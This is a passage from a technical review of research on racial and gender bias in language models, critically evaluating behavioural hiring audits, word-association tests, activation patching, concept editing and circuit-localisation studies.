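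On this view, a model that recognises a Black-associated name but ignores it when deciding on a loan is behaving fairly, as it should. Tripathy and Buckmann call this suppression. Cyberey and colleagues also accept that biased representations need not lead to unfair outcomes, so they measure the effect on decisions.

The critic can add that no capable model could pass the steering test. A researcher with access to the activations can make a model deny loans to people with long surnames or from a particular county. If being steerable in this way counted as bias, every model would be biased against every group it can recognise, and a lender could not use the finding to choose between models.

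Erasing the information would also have drawbacks. A model that can't recognise a group can't help an auditor detect discrimination against it, and may mistranslate text or address people incorrectly. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that demographic representations may serve legitimate purposes and that removing them could make a model perform worse, but leave open whether developers should try.

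A test of 1,500 applications shows how the model treated those applications, but a lender needs to know how it will treat the next 100,000. The wording of the files will vary, and the lender may change the instructions or fine-tune the model on its own records. If the model's equal treatment depends on a delicate balance between opposing pathways, one of these changes might make the treatment unequal. A model without such pathways would be safer, even if both models had passed the same test.

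This reply is reasonable, but it turns hidden bias into a prediction that some realistic change will produce unequal outputs, which researchers can test by making the change and looking at the outputs. If a gap appears, a wider behavioural test could have found it. If no realistic change produces one, the critic is right that nobody has been treated unfairly. Internal analysis could still be useful if it helped auditors choose which changes to try, as steering might have done for Fin-Llama3. To show this, researchers would have to use the activations to predict which prompts will produce a gap, and then find more gaps than a search of the outputs alone that took the same effort. None of these studies makes that comparison.

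## Models that pass one bias test and fail another

A bias may be harmless if no realistic prompt ever brings it out. More often, a biased model passes one behavioural test and fails another. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models acting as hiring managers were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man. The same models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. An auditor who recorded only the hiring decisions would have missed the pay gap.

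Researchers can show that such a bias exists by asking the model the right question, without examining its activations. Internal analysis might still explain why two tests disagree, or offer a way to remove the bias. It would be even more useful if it could predict which test the model will fail next.

### Explicit and implicit tests

An explicit test is a direct question about a group, such as whether the model agrees that Black people are more associated with weapons than white people. An implicit test is a different task, such as pairing words, in which the model's answers can reveal a stereotype. In psychology, "implicit" describes associations that people make automatically. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) points out that a word-association task doesn't show whether an answer was automatic, and that "indirect" may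 be a better name for it. A language model answers both kinds of test by predicting the next token, so for models the difference is in what the question is about.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) states a common view of why the two kinds of test disagree. Alignment, the further training that turns a base model into a well-behaved assistant, teaches the model to give the unbiased answer when someone asks for it, but the biased association still guides the model's decisions.

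*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refuses to choose when asked whether a Brahmin or a Chamar, a member of a historically oppressed Indian caste, should lead a temple committee. When the same model is asked to fill the blank in a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred", it chooses the Brahmin. Across seven models, the refusal rate for caste was 8.7% when the description was negative and 1.0% when it was positive.

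Their figures show that the task format clearly matters, but explicit tasks do not consistently produce fewer stereotyped answers than implicit ones. When GPT-5.4-mini had to allocate authority or resources between two groups, an explicit task, it refused 22.9% of the prompts and gave the stereotyped answer to all the others. When it completed sentences, an implicit task, it refused 1.6% and gave the stereotyped answer to 57.4% of the rest. Even if refusals count as unbiased, the explicit task produced more stereotyped answers, about 77% against 56%. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave stereotyped answers only 15.6% of the time on another explicit task, judging which of two scenarios was more plausible.

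### Word associations in Llama 3

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for the cause of such a disagreement. They wrote 9,232 prompts in closely matched explicit and implicit versions. An implicit prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. An explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that black was more related to one word and white to the other. The negative words concerned weapons, guilt or unpleasantness.

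| Llama 3 70B | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees that "black" goes with the negative word | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the bias on one test and increased it on the other, but the increase may not mean that the association became stronger. Sun and colleagues had the model always give its most likely answer, so a model that prefers "black" for "grenade" by 51% to 49% chooses it every time. The score therefore measures how consistently the model leans one way across prompts. Base models are worse at following instructions and may react more to word order, which Sun and colleagues varied. This would pull their scores towards 50%. Comparing the probabilities would show whether alignment strengthened the association or only made the answers more consistent.

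The aligned model seems to have scored high on the implicit test because it treated "black" as a colour unless something else in the prompt indicated race. The score hardly changed, at 93.6%, when the prompt began by telling the model to consider black and white purely as colours, but it fell to 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two colour words.

#### Reading "black" as a race or a colour

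Sun and colleagues tested this with an unusual form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on an implicit prompt and store the activation at "black" or "white" in one layer.
2. Run it on a question that asks what a placeholder word refers to, with "race" and "color" as the options, and put the stored activation in the placeholder's position at an early layer.
3. Record how much the probabilities of "race" and "color" change compared with an unpatched run.

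They repeated this for every layer and combined the results:

race-blind score = average change in P("color") − average change in P("race").

A positive score means the activation makes the model answer "color", and a negative score means it makes the model answer "race". The word "something" was chosen as the placeholder because it left the two answers about equally likely before the patch.

| Words in the original prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
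|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same, described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, "black" in a word-association prompt scored almost exactly the same as "black" in a prompt that was explicitly about colours. Names had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the aligned model processes "black" mostly as a colour when the word is ambiguous.

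The evidence that alignment caused this is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's near-zero scores as a sign that it represents both meanings. But the base model also scored near zero for DeShawn and Jake, and for prompts explicitly about colours. The gap between names and colours on implicit prompts was 0.534 in the aligned model and 0.016 in the base model. If the method can't distinguish a person's name from a colour in the base model, its result for "black" in that model is weak evidence about which meanings the model represents, and the model may just be bad at answering the question.

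Like a probe, this kind of patching also shows only what the model encodes. It doesn't measure an indirect effect on the biased answer, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

#### Making the model read "black" as a race

To test the effect on behaviour, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts, ten layers at a time. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, with the largest drop in the association with weapons, from 90% to 57.5%. Insertion worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. We would expect the same pattern from almost any change made at the word's position, because by the later layers the attention heads have already copied much of its meaning to other positions.

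They do not report a control that inserts activations from an unrelated phrase. This control matters because a garbled "black" would also push the answers towards 50%, by making them more random.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues lowered the implicit score to 42.4% by training the model on 431 examples that paired an ambiguous question about black and white with an answer about race. The score was 42.3% when they trained only the early layers and 58.7% when they trained only the late layers. Training only the early layers also did less harm to the model's ability to follow instructions than training all the layers. The share of cases in which the model failed to give a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7% after training the early layers, and to 16.8% after training all of them.

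However, the training answers covered more than the meaning of a word. One was about how Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement and corporate bias. A model trained on such answers learns to discuss racial unfairness, which could reduce stereotyped pairings by itself.

### Did a safeguard fail to activate?

Sun and colleagues propose that an aligned model has safeguards that respond to race, but that these stay inactive when the model interprets "black" as a colour, so the stereotype affects its output. They compare this with people who avoid mentioning race to seem unprejudiced, and so overlook their own bias.

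The main difficulty is that the disagreement between the tests was found in the 70B model, while the patching scores come from the 8B model. The aligned 8B model agreed with the stereotype in 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.13% for the 70B model. The 8B model failed both tests, so it did not show the disagreement that the theory is supposed to explain. One could reply that the 8B model's patching score on explicit prompts was near zero, halfway between race and colour, and that its safeguards may have stayed inactive there too. But then the study has no patching result from a model whose safeguards worked on one test and not on the other.

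Another method, illustrated with examples from the 70B models, had each model describe its own activations for "black" and "white" in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model, which fits the theory. But the aligned model averaged only 52 such descriptions on explicit prompts, while the base model averaged 96 on implicit ones. A model can evidently mention race less in these descriptions and still reject the stereotype.

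Another, simpler explanation is that the task measures what models associate with colours. Revolvers and rifles are often black, while gelato, one of the harmless items, rarely is. English also has expressions such as "blacklist" and "black market". A model that had learned these associations, but none about Black people, could still pair "black" with "rifle" and "guilty". It would do the same when instructed to consider only colours, as the aligned model did, and would stop when the prompt used names.

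Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the models link the colour black with negative concepts. They count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for judging how a text might affect its readers, but meeting it does not show that the model encodes a stereotype about Black people, let alone that a safeguard normally suppresses it.

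The insertion experiment can't decide between the two explanations. Inserting race into the activations changes the question from one about colours to one about people, so the colour associations should weaken whether or not a safeguard exists. Other experiments could tell them apart:

- Ask the model to choose between "black" and "green". If it still pairs "black" with "guilty", the association doesn't depend on a contrast between two racial groups.
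- Count refusals separately in the test with names. The score treats every answer except the biased one as unbiased, so 38.5% could reflect a safeguard that makes the model refuse or a model that has no strong preference.
- Find the direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests, remove it, and repeat the test with names. If the stereotype appears, the safeguard was suppressing it.

A model can also recognise race and still treat people unfairly. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models from OpenAI and Anthropic guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant also reported the colour of a chip, and the model had to estimate how reliable the participant was. A report with a reliability of 0.5 carries no information, so Arnold and colleagues treat that estimate as declining to assess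 the person. In the most extreme case, a model declined to assess 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white, often explaining that it was not taking race into account.

When the models did assess a Black reporter, they rated them as slightly more reliable, and an average can hide both this and the refusals. If a model declines at those rates and otherwise assigns a reliability of 0.80 to Black reporters and 0.68 to white ones (invented figures), the overall average is 0.66 for both. Here the harm came from a model that detected race and then discarded the evidence, so making models more sensitive to race could replace one bias with another. Arnold and colleagues found this bias in the outputs by counting the declined cases, which audits often exclude.

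### Hiring bias under realistic prompts

Hiring tests that use applicants' names to signal race avoid the ambiguity of the word "black", which can also mean a colour. Karvonen and Marks first ran an audit that all four of the open models they tested passed. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology and gave them to each model with one of four instructions against discrimination. With these simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in every model.

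The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points. Having the models reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps in interview rates were about 12 points, and they always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing all phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

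Some of this increase may come from the acceptance rate. With the simple prompts, the open models accepted 86 to 95% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. Suppose a Black-associated name multiplies a candidate's odds of an interview by 1.5. If the model accepts 95% of white candidates, it will accept 96.6% of Black candidates, a gap of 1.6 points. If it accepts 50% of white candidates, it will accept 60% of Black candidates, a gap of 10 points. The realistic prompts lowered Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%, so its bias may already have been present with the simple prompts. Recording logits in the simple test would show whether it was.

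#### Written reasoning that never mentions race

Karvonen and Marks also checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the bias, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had further training in step-by-step reasoning. In a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent group on 63 résumés, and its reasoning acknowledged the group in none of them.

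In one pair, the model invited Tamika Williams to an interview because her technical skills from military work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Each explanation is plausible, so a manager who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias. Comparing the two reveals it and requires only the model's outputs. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found bias in models' stated reasons for denying mortgages by comparing two versions of each application.

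#### Audits in 2026

Later audits have mostly confirmed the direction of the hiring bias but found smaller gaps. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same set of résumés with seven models. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-associated names, usually by 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the gaps were smaller because the models always reasoned before answering.

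They also found that models are not always silent about race. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed, and many of the biases they tested for were above that threshold. Grok 4.1 Fast, the most open model, mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes remarked that a name probably belonged to a member of an underrepresented minority.

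In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 24,024 pairs of applications for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts named the employer and the location but didn't describe the company's culture, so the study doesn't test whether a richer prompt would widen the gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant racial gap in hiring in newer models. Fuentes and Mueller found none in three small models, but suspected that those models had a hidden bias.

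The preference for women also appears outside the United States. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models that assessed Japanese résumés for Japanese companies. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender did not remove it.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, using résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled candidates. In ten comparisons between a base model and its aligned version, alignment made the advantages for women and for Black candidates each about five times as large.

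Alignment also made the models weigh qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as heavily, whereas the base models' choices had been close to random. Most of the increase for women and Black candidates could therefore have come from the models becoming more responsive to everything in the résumé, rather than from learning to discriminate. The same may be true of the increase in word associations that Sun and colleagues found.

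Wang and colleagues also measured, at each layer of Olmo 3 32B, how far a change in the candidate's group moved the activation towards choosing that candidate. Alignment raised this measure in the last layer by 0.440 for Black candidates and 0.267 for women, and lowered it by 0.083 for disabled candidates. These changes match the model's behaviour, but a match was almost guaranteed because the last layer's activation largely determines the answer. The divergence in earlier layers is more informative because it suggests roughly where the preference develops, although this kind of measurement doesn't identify the parts of the model that cause it.

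### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Removing names and pronouns from résumés may not prevent this bias, because other details can still indicate a candidate's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymised résumés and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could hardly infer a candidate's ethnicity when the résumé didn't list the languages they spoke. When it did, the model recognised Chinese, Malay and Tamil candidates in at least 98% of cases. The model relied more on hobbies and volunteering to infer gender. Removing every such detail would also remove information that an employer may need.

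Karvonen and Marks instead changed the activations, using a method called affine concept editing. For each layer, they computed the average activation for white-associated prompts, r₊, and for Black-associated prompts, r₋. They divided the difference between the averages by the standard deviation σ of each number in the activation, so that numbers with a wide normal range would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1:

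u = d ÷ |d|, where d = (r₊ − r₋) ÷ σ.

They then found the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).

While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

They did the same for gender, and subtracted both corrections at every token and in every layer.

Suppose white-associated prompts average 11 along the race direction and Black-associated prompts average 9. Moving activations to the midpoint, 10, shifts one at 11.5 down by 1.5 and one at 9 up by 1, which makes them equal along that direction. Setting both to zero would also make them equal, but it would move them by about ten units, far outside the model's normal range. This may be why setting the values to zero severely damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials, while moving them to the midpoint did not.

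The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all. To assess side effects, Karvonen and Marks measured the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the share of candidates the model accepted under realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
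| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the four models lost little general knowledge. The change in acceptance rates is more troubling. Karvonen and Marks attribute it mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't easily explain a rise of 13.5 points in Gemma 3 12B. If Black candidates had a 12-point advantage and the edit raised all white candidates to the same rate, the average would rise by only 6 points. Correcting an equally large gender gap in the same way would add at most another 6. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient under the realistic prompts, although acceptance fell slightly under the simple ones, from 85.6% to 84.9%. An employer would have to check, with prompts like their own,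 whether the edited model still chose the right people.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from short, artificial scenarios that signalled race with names or explicit labels, then applied them to real résumés. The best evidence for the method is that the edit also worked when the only sign of race was a college affiliation. Across this test and another demanding one, gaps of up to 7.6 points typically fell below 2.5.

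### Race subspaces that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a similar idea. They had two smaller models, Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, make admissions and hiring decisions about fictional applicants. They used distributed alignment search to train a subspace (500 directions in Gemma) so that swapping two applicants' values in it would have the same effect as swapping their names. The swap had that effect in up to 85% of cases. They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

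They measured bias by comparing decisions on the same qualifications under names from four racial groups:

bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions,

where 1 means acceptance and 0 rejection. The score is 0 if the decisions never differ and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Averaging reduced Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring. Instructions against discrimination often made matters worse. One of them more than doubled the hiring score, and several others caused Gemma to reject everybody, which counts as perfectly fair by this measure.

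Nguyen and Tan then tested whether the subspace from the admissions task worked elsewhere.

| New setting | Original bias score | After averaging race | After removing a random subspace | Change in acceptance from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | +4.3 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | −37.2 points |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | +20.5 points |

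The paper presents the transfer to hiring as a success, but removing a random subspace also nearly halved the score. With the bulleted list, the score fell mainly because the model accepted only 4% of applicants instead of 41%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the whole activation with an average worked almost as well, with a score of 5.05, so targeting the race subspace had no clear advantage. The results for Llama were even weaker.

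The original decisions also show that the result of a behavioural test can depend on how the prompt conveys race. When names signalled race, Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. When the prompt stated race directly, it admitted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants. Behavioural tests alone were enough to reveal this reversal in which group the model favoured.

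Several differences could explain why one method transferred and the other did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and computed their directions from 116 varied scenarios, while Nguyen and Tan trained on a single template for each task. The size of the change may also matter. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of the 2,048 available directions in Gemma, about a quarter, at the last token, just before the model answers. Distributed alignment search selects for any directions that reproduce the change in decision, so the subspace may have included parts of the decision as well as the applicant's race. Researchers would have to try both methods on the same models and prompts to find out which difference mattered.

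### Finding a bias and explaining it

Karvonen and Marks tried to predict bias from models' internals. They used simple prompts, on which the models' decisions seemed fair, and looked for SAE features that affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Models in which more of these features concerned race or gender tended to become more biased under realistic prompts. But they drew no firm conclusion, because they tested few models and could have done the analysis in many ways. They also tried to predict which instructions against discrimination would fail, but got inconsistent results.

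Arcuschin and colleagues searched for biases without using the tested model's weights or activations, so their method can examine commercial models. They had one language model read a sample of applications and suggest features that might affect decisions. Their system then wrote versions of each application with and without the feature and tested whether the decisions changed. It found the known biases of race and gender, and also some that nobody had listed in advance, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in a job that did not require Spanish. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the system detected 85% of them. It can only find biases that the first language model suggests.

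Behavioural tests therefore found the biases in both Llama 3 and the hiring models once researchers changed the question or added realistic detail. Studies of the models' internals then produced a possible explanation for the word associations, though the colour reading leaves it in doubt. They also produced a remedy for the hiring gaps that worked better than instructions, but an employer can use it only on a model whose weights are available.

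## Whether a bias has a stable circuit of its own

In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by changing activations in every layer. A developer might prefer to disable only the few connections that produce a bias, but that would work only if the bias were localised, stable and separate from the rest of what the model does.

A bias is localised if a small share of the model's connections, or edges, produces most of it. The tests for faithfulness and completeness can show this, with random sets of edges as a control. The circuit is stable if a search finds mostly the same edges after the prompt is reworded, or after further training on unrelated text that leaves the bias unchanged. It is separate if disabling it does little harm to the model's other abilities. A bias can meet one of these conditions without the others. For example, 1% of the edges might produce most of the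 bias, but the model's grammar might depend on all of those edges too.

Chandna and colleagues examined all three questions for nationality and gender bias in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2 7B. They concluded that the bias was localised, but that its edges were unstable and shared with other tasks. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) drew the same conclusions about a different bias. However, the two studies measured bias differently and located it in different layers of the same models, so they agree less than their conclusions suggest.

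### Positive words as a measure of bias

Chandna and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 224 nationalities, such as "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so". They also wrote two for each of 320 professions, such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". For each prompt, they took the model's ten most likely next words. For nationalities, they added each word to the prompt and used a sentiment classifier to label the result as positive or negative. For professions, they counted the words associated with men or women.

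They considered two measures, each averaged over the prompts:

L1 = probability of positive words − probability of negative words

L2 = probability of positive words

For professions, "male" and "female" replace "positive" and "negative". The main results use L2, which measures how positively a model completes the sentences on average. L2 does not measure the gap between groups, as two invented models show.

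| | "Afghan people are so" | "French people are so" | L1 | L2 | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed model | 0.5 positive, 0.2 negative | 0.5 positive, 0.2 negative | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uneven model | 0.2 positive, 0.6 negative | 0.8 positive, 0.1 negative | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.1 |

L2 can't distinguish the two models, and L1 gives the even-handed one the higher score. To measure nationality bias, a researcher would have to compare the balance of positive and negative words across nationalities. L1 works better for professions, because the words it subtracts are themselves male and female.

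Chandna and colleagues also sorted the nationalities into a positively biased and a negatively biased set, depending on whether a positive or a negative word was more probable. But this method labels every nationality as biased, even if the model treats them all alike. Llama 2 completed the sentence positively for 216 of the 224 nationalities, which may only mean that it usually completes such sentences positively, whatever the nationality. The sentiment classifier also read the nationality along with the completion, so any bias in the classifier could affect the scores.

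They chose L2 over L1 because the important edges, run alone, reproduced it more closely. For the positive nationalities in GPT-2 small, with "Emirati" as the replacement word, the circuit differed from the full model by 0.377 on L1 and 0.040 on L2. This is a poor reason to prefer a measure of bias, because it favours whatever the circuit can reproduce. L2 also has an advantage in this comparison because it ranges from 0 to 1, while L1 ranges from −1 to 1.

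### Forty per cent of which edges?

The main evidence for localisation is that ablating "40% of the top edges" lowered L2 by more than 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama 2. GPT-2 large required 60%. Chandna and colleagues conclude that a few edges encode the bias, but they don't state whether the percentages refer to all the edges in the model or to the smaller set of top edges that they disabled to reduce bias in the same study.

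| Model | All edges | 40% or 60% of all edges | Top edges disabled to reduce bias | 40% or 60% of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 12,996 | 400 | 160 |
| GPT-2 large | 810,703 | 486,422 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,592,881 | 637,152 | 3,000 | 1,200 |

Disabling all 400 top edges in GPT-2 small reduced the bias by only 20 to 36%, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than 90% from 160 of them. The percentages therefore probably refer to the whole model. In that case, the result is not evidence that the bias is localised, since replacing 637,000 connections in Llama 2 would disrupt almost any behaviour.

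Chandna and colleagues report that only a few layers contribute to the important edges, but for Llama 2 they list layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of the model's 32 layers.

### Edges that follow the wording

The important edges seem to depend more on a sentence's form than on its meaning. The two nationality sentences mean almost the same thing, but one starts with the added phrase "As expected", and their important edges hardly overlapped. The two profession sentences, about a mistake and a miracle, have opposite meanings, but their important edges overlapped substantially, and they have the same structure and differ in only two words.

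Adding "As expected" also changed what the GPT-2 models wrote. The number of nationalities with mostly positive completions rose from 92 to 141 in GPT-2 small and fell from 139 to 69 in GPT-2 large. Some of the change in edges may reflect this change in behaviour. This explanation is less likely for Llama 2, which gave mostly positive completions for 216 nationalities with either sentence.

The strongest edges were more stable than the full lists. For the positive nationalities in GPT-2 small, the same two edges ranked in the top three for both sentences. One runs from the last MLP layer to the output, and the other from the first MLP layer to the third. In GPT-2 large, two of the top three edges also matched. Most of the instability must therefore be further down the ranking, where edges with nearly equal scores can swap places around the cut-off. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language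 Model Generalization* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing the all-or-nothing circuit with a continuous "soft circuit".

A low overlap should also be compared with the overlap between two samples of the same prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies how models grade text, reports both figures. On one task in Qwen 2.5 7B, circuits for an instruction and a reworded version overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording changed the circuit no more than drawing new examples did. Chandna and colleagues give no such baseline, and some of their samples are tiny. Llama 2's negative set, for example, contains only eight nationalities.

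They also fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences. They state, without giving a figure, that the bias did not change, but the important edges changed noticeably in all three models. The models may now produce the bias by another route, or the old edges may still work and only their ranking has changed. Disabling the original edges in the fine-tuned models would help to decide between these explanations. It would also show developers whether a bias fix found before an update still works after it.

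### What it costs to disable the edges

To reduce bias, Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top edges with those from a prompt containing a neutral word. They then tested the models on CoLA, a benchmark in which models judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Each cell gives the change in bias, then the change in the CoLA score.

| Sentence used to find the edges | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 7B |
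|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.88%, −22.6% | +8.89%, −3.09% | −9.16%, −2.10% |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.37%, −18.13% | −71.30%, −4.67% | −35.40%, −0.01% |
| "The doctor did a mistake…" | −21.85%, −0.66% | −2.87%, −6.43% | −28.84%, −5.70% |
| "The doctor did a miracle…" | −19.86%, −2.55% | −1.15%, −10.00% | −25.00%, −7.08% |

Chandna and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between reducing bias and preserving other abilities, but its size varies greatly. In GPT-2 small, reducing nationality bias seriously damaged the model's grammar, while reducing gender bias damaged it very little. One intervention in Llama 2 cut bias by 35.40% with almost no loss of other abilities, while one in GPT-2 large made the bias worse and still lowered the grammar score.

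The losses are also weak evidence that bias and grammar rely on the same edges. In the language tests, the replacement activations came from garbled copies of the test sentences, for instance with every noun changed to "XYZ". Sending garbled information through any 400 busy edges might damage a model's judgement of grammar. The study didn't test random edges for comparison, so it can't show that the edges involved in bias are especially important for grammar.

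### "We" and "they" in four models

Prama and colleagues provide such a comparison in their study of "us versus them" bias, in which a model writes more positively about a group when the prompt calls the group "we" rather than "they". Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities with four templates, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They tested the same three models as Chandna and colleagues, plus Llama 3 8B. They identified positive and negative words using a list of happiness ratings instead of a classifier.

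Although the two teams defined L1 and L2 in the same way, Chandna and colleagues used L2 and replaced the nationality with a real word, "Emirati", while Prama and colleagues used L1 and replaced the identity with a placeholder, "abc". Both teams made their choice largely because it brought the circuit's score closer to the full model's. Prama and colleagues compared absolute errors, which favour L1 because its scores were lower. As a share of the full model's score, the error with "abc" was smaller for L2 in six of eight comparisons.

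Replacing the identity with "abc" causes a more basic problem. The bias in question is the difference between "we" and "they", but "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and "Consider yourself abc. We are so" both contain "we", so comparing them reveals edges that respond to the identity rather than the pronoun. Prama and colleagues had a second replacement that changed the pronoun, but did not use it for their main results. They searched the "we" and "they" prompts separately, which can show whether information about the identity takes different routes in the two cases, but doesn't isolate the effect of the pronoun.

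#### Faithfulness against the full model's score

Prama and colleagues ran only the 30 highest-ranked edges and reported how far the resulting score was from the full model's. They say these circuits recover a substantial part of the bias, but the recovery looks less substantial when the errors are divided by the full model's scores.

| Model | Full L1 score with "we" | Error of the 30-edge circuit | Full L1 score with "they" | Error of the 30-edge circuit |
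|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 61% | 0.293 | 69% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.250 | 86% | 0.289 | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.175 | 81% | 0.246 | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.233 | 64% | 0.267 | 71% |

If the circuits fell short of the full scores, they recovered 14 to 39% of those scores. Thirty edges are fewer than 0.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small, so a larger circuit might recover much more, and the bias could still be fairly localised.

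The full scores are puzzling because all four models were more positive after "they" than after "we" (a higher L1 means more positive completions). This is the reverse of the bias the study set out to explain. The expected bias appeared when the models wrote 30 tokens instead of one. Llama 2's sentiment score was then 0.228 for "we" and 0.119 for "they", and the difference was significant in every model. But the circuit search used the next-word measure, so the edges it found may not be the ones responsible for the bias in longer text.

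#### Random edges do as much damage

Prama and colleagues also report that removing the top 5% of edges lowered the "EAP score" by at least 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama 3. But when they actually patched the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 small, the measured bias fell by only 5.66%. The drop in the EAP score, which is an estimate, is therefore poor evidence that so few edges produce the bias.

The patching experiment compared the top edges with an equal number of randomly chosen, highly active edges. The table shows the results for 1% of the edges, along with scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a text.

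| Model | Bias, top edges | Bias, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −3.24% | −1.62% | −7.00% | −5.45% |
| GPT-2 large | −14.76% | −5.69% | −23.68% | −28.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | −26.41% | −6.27% | −64.23% | −65.57% |
| Llama 3 8B | −35.60% | −9.88% | −53.98% | −50.44% |

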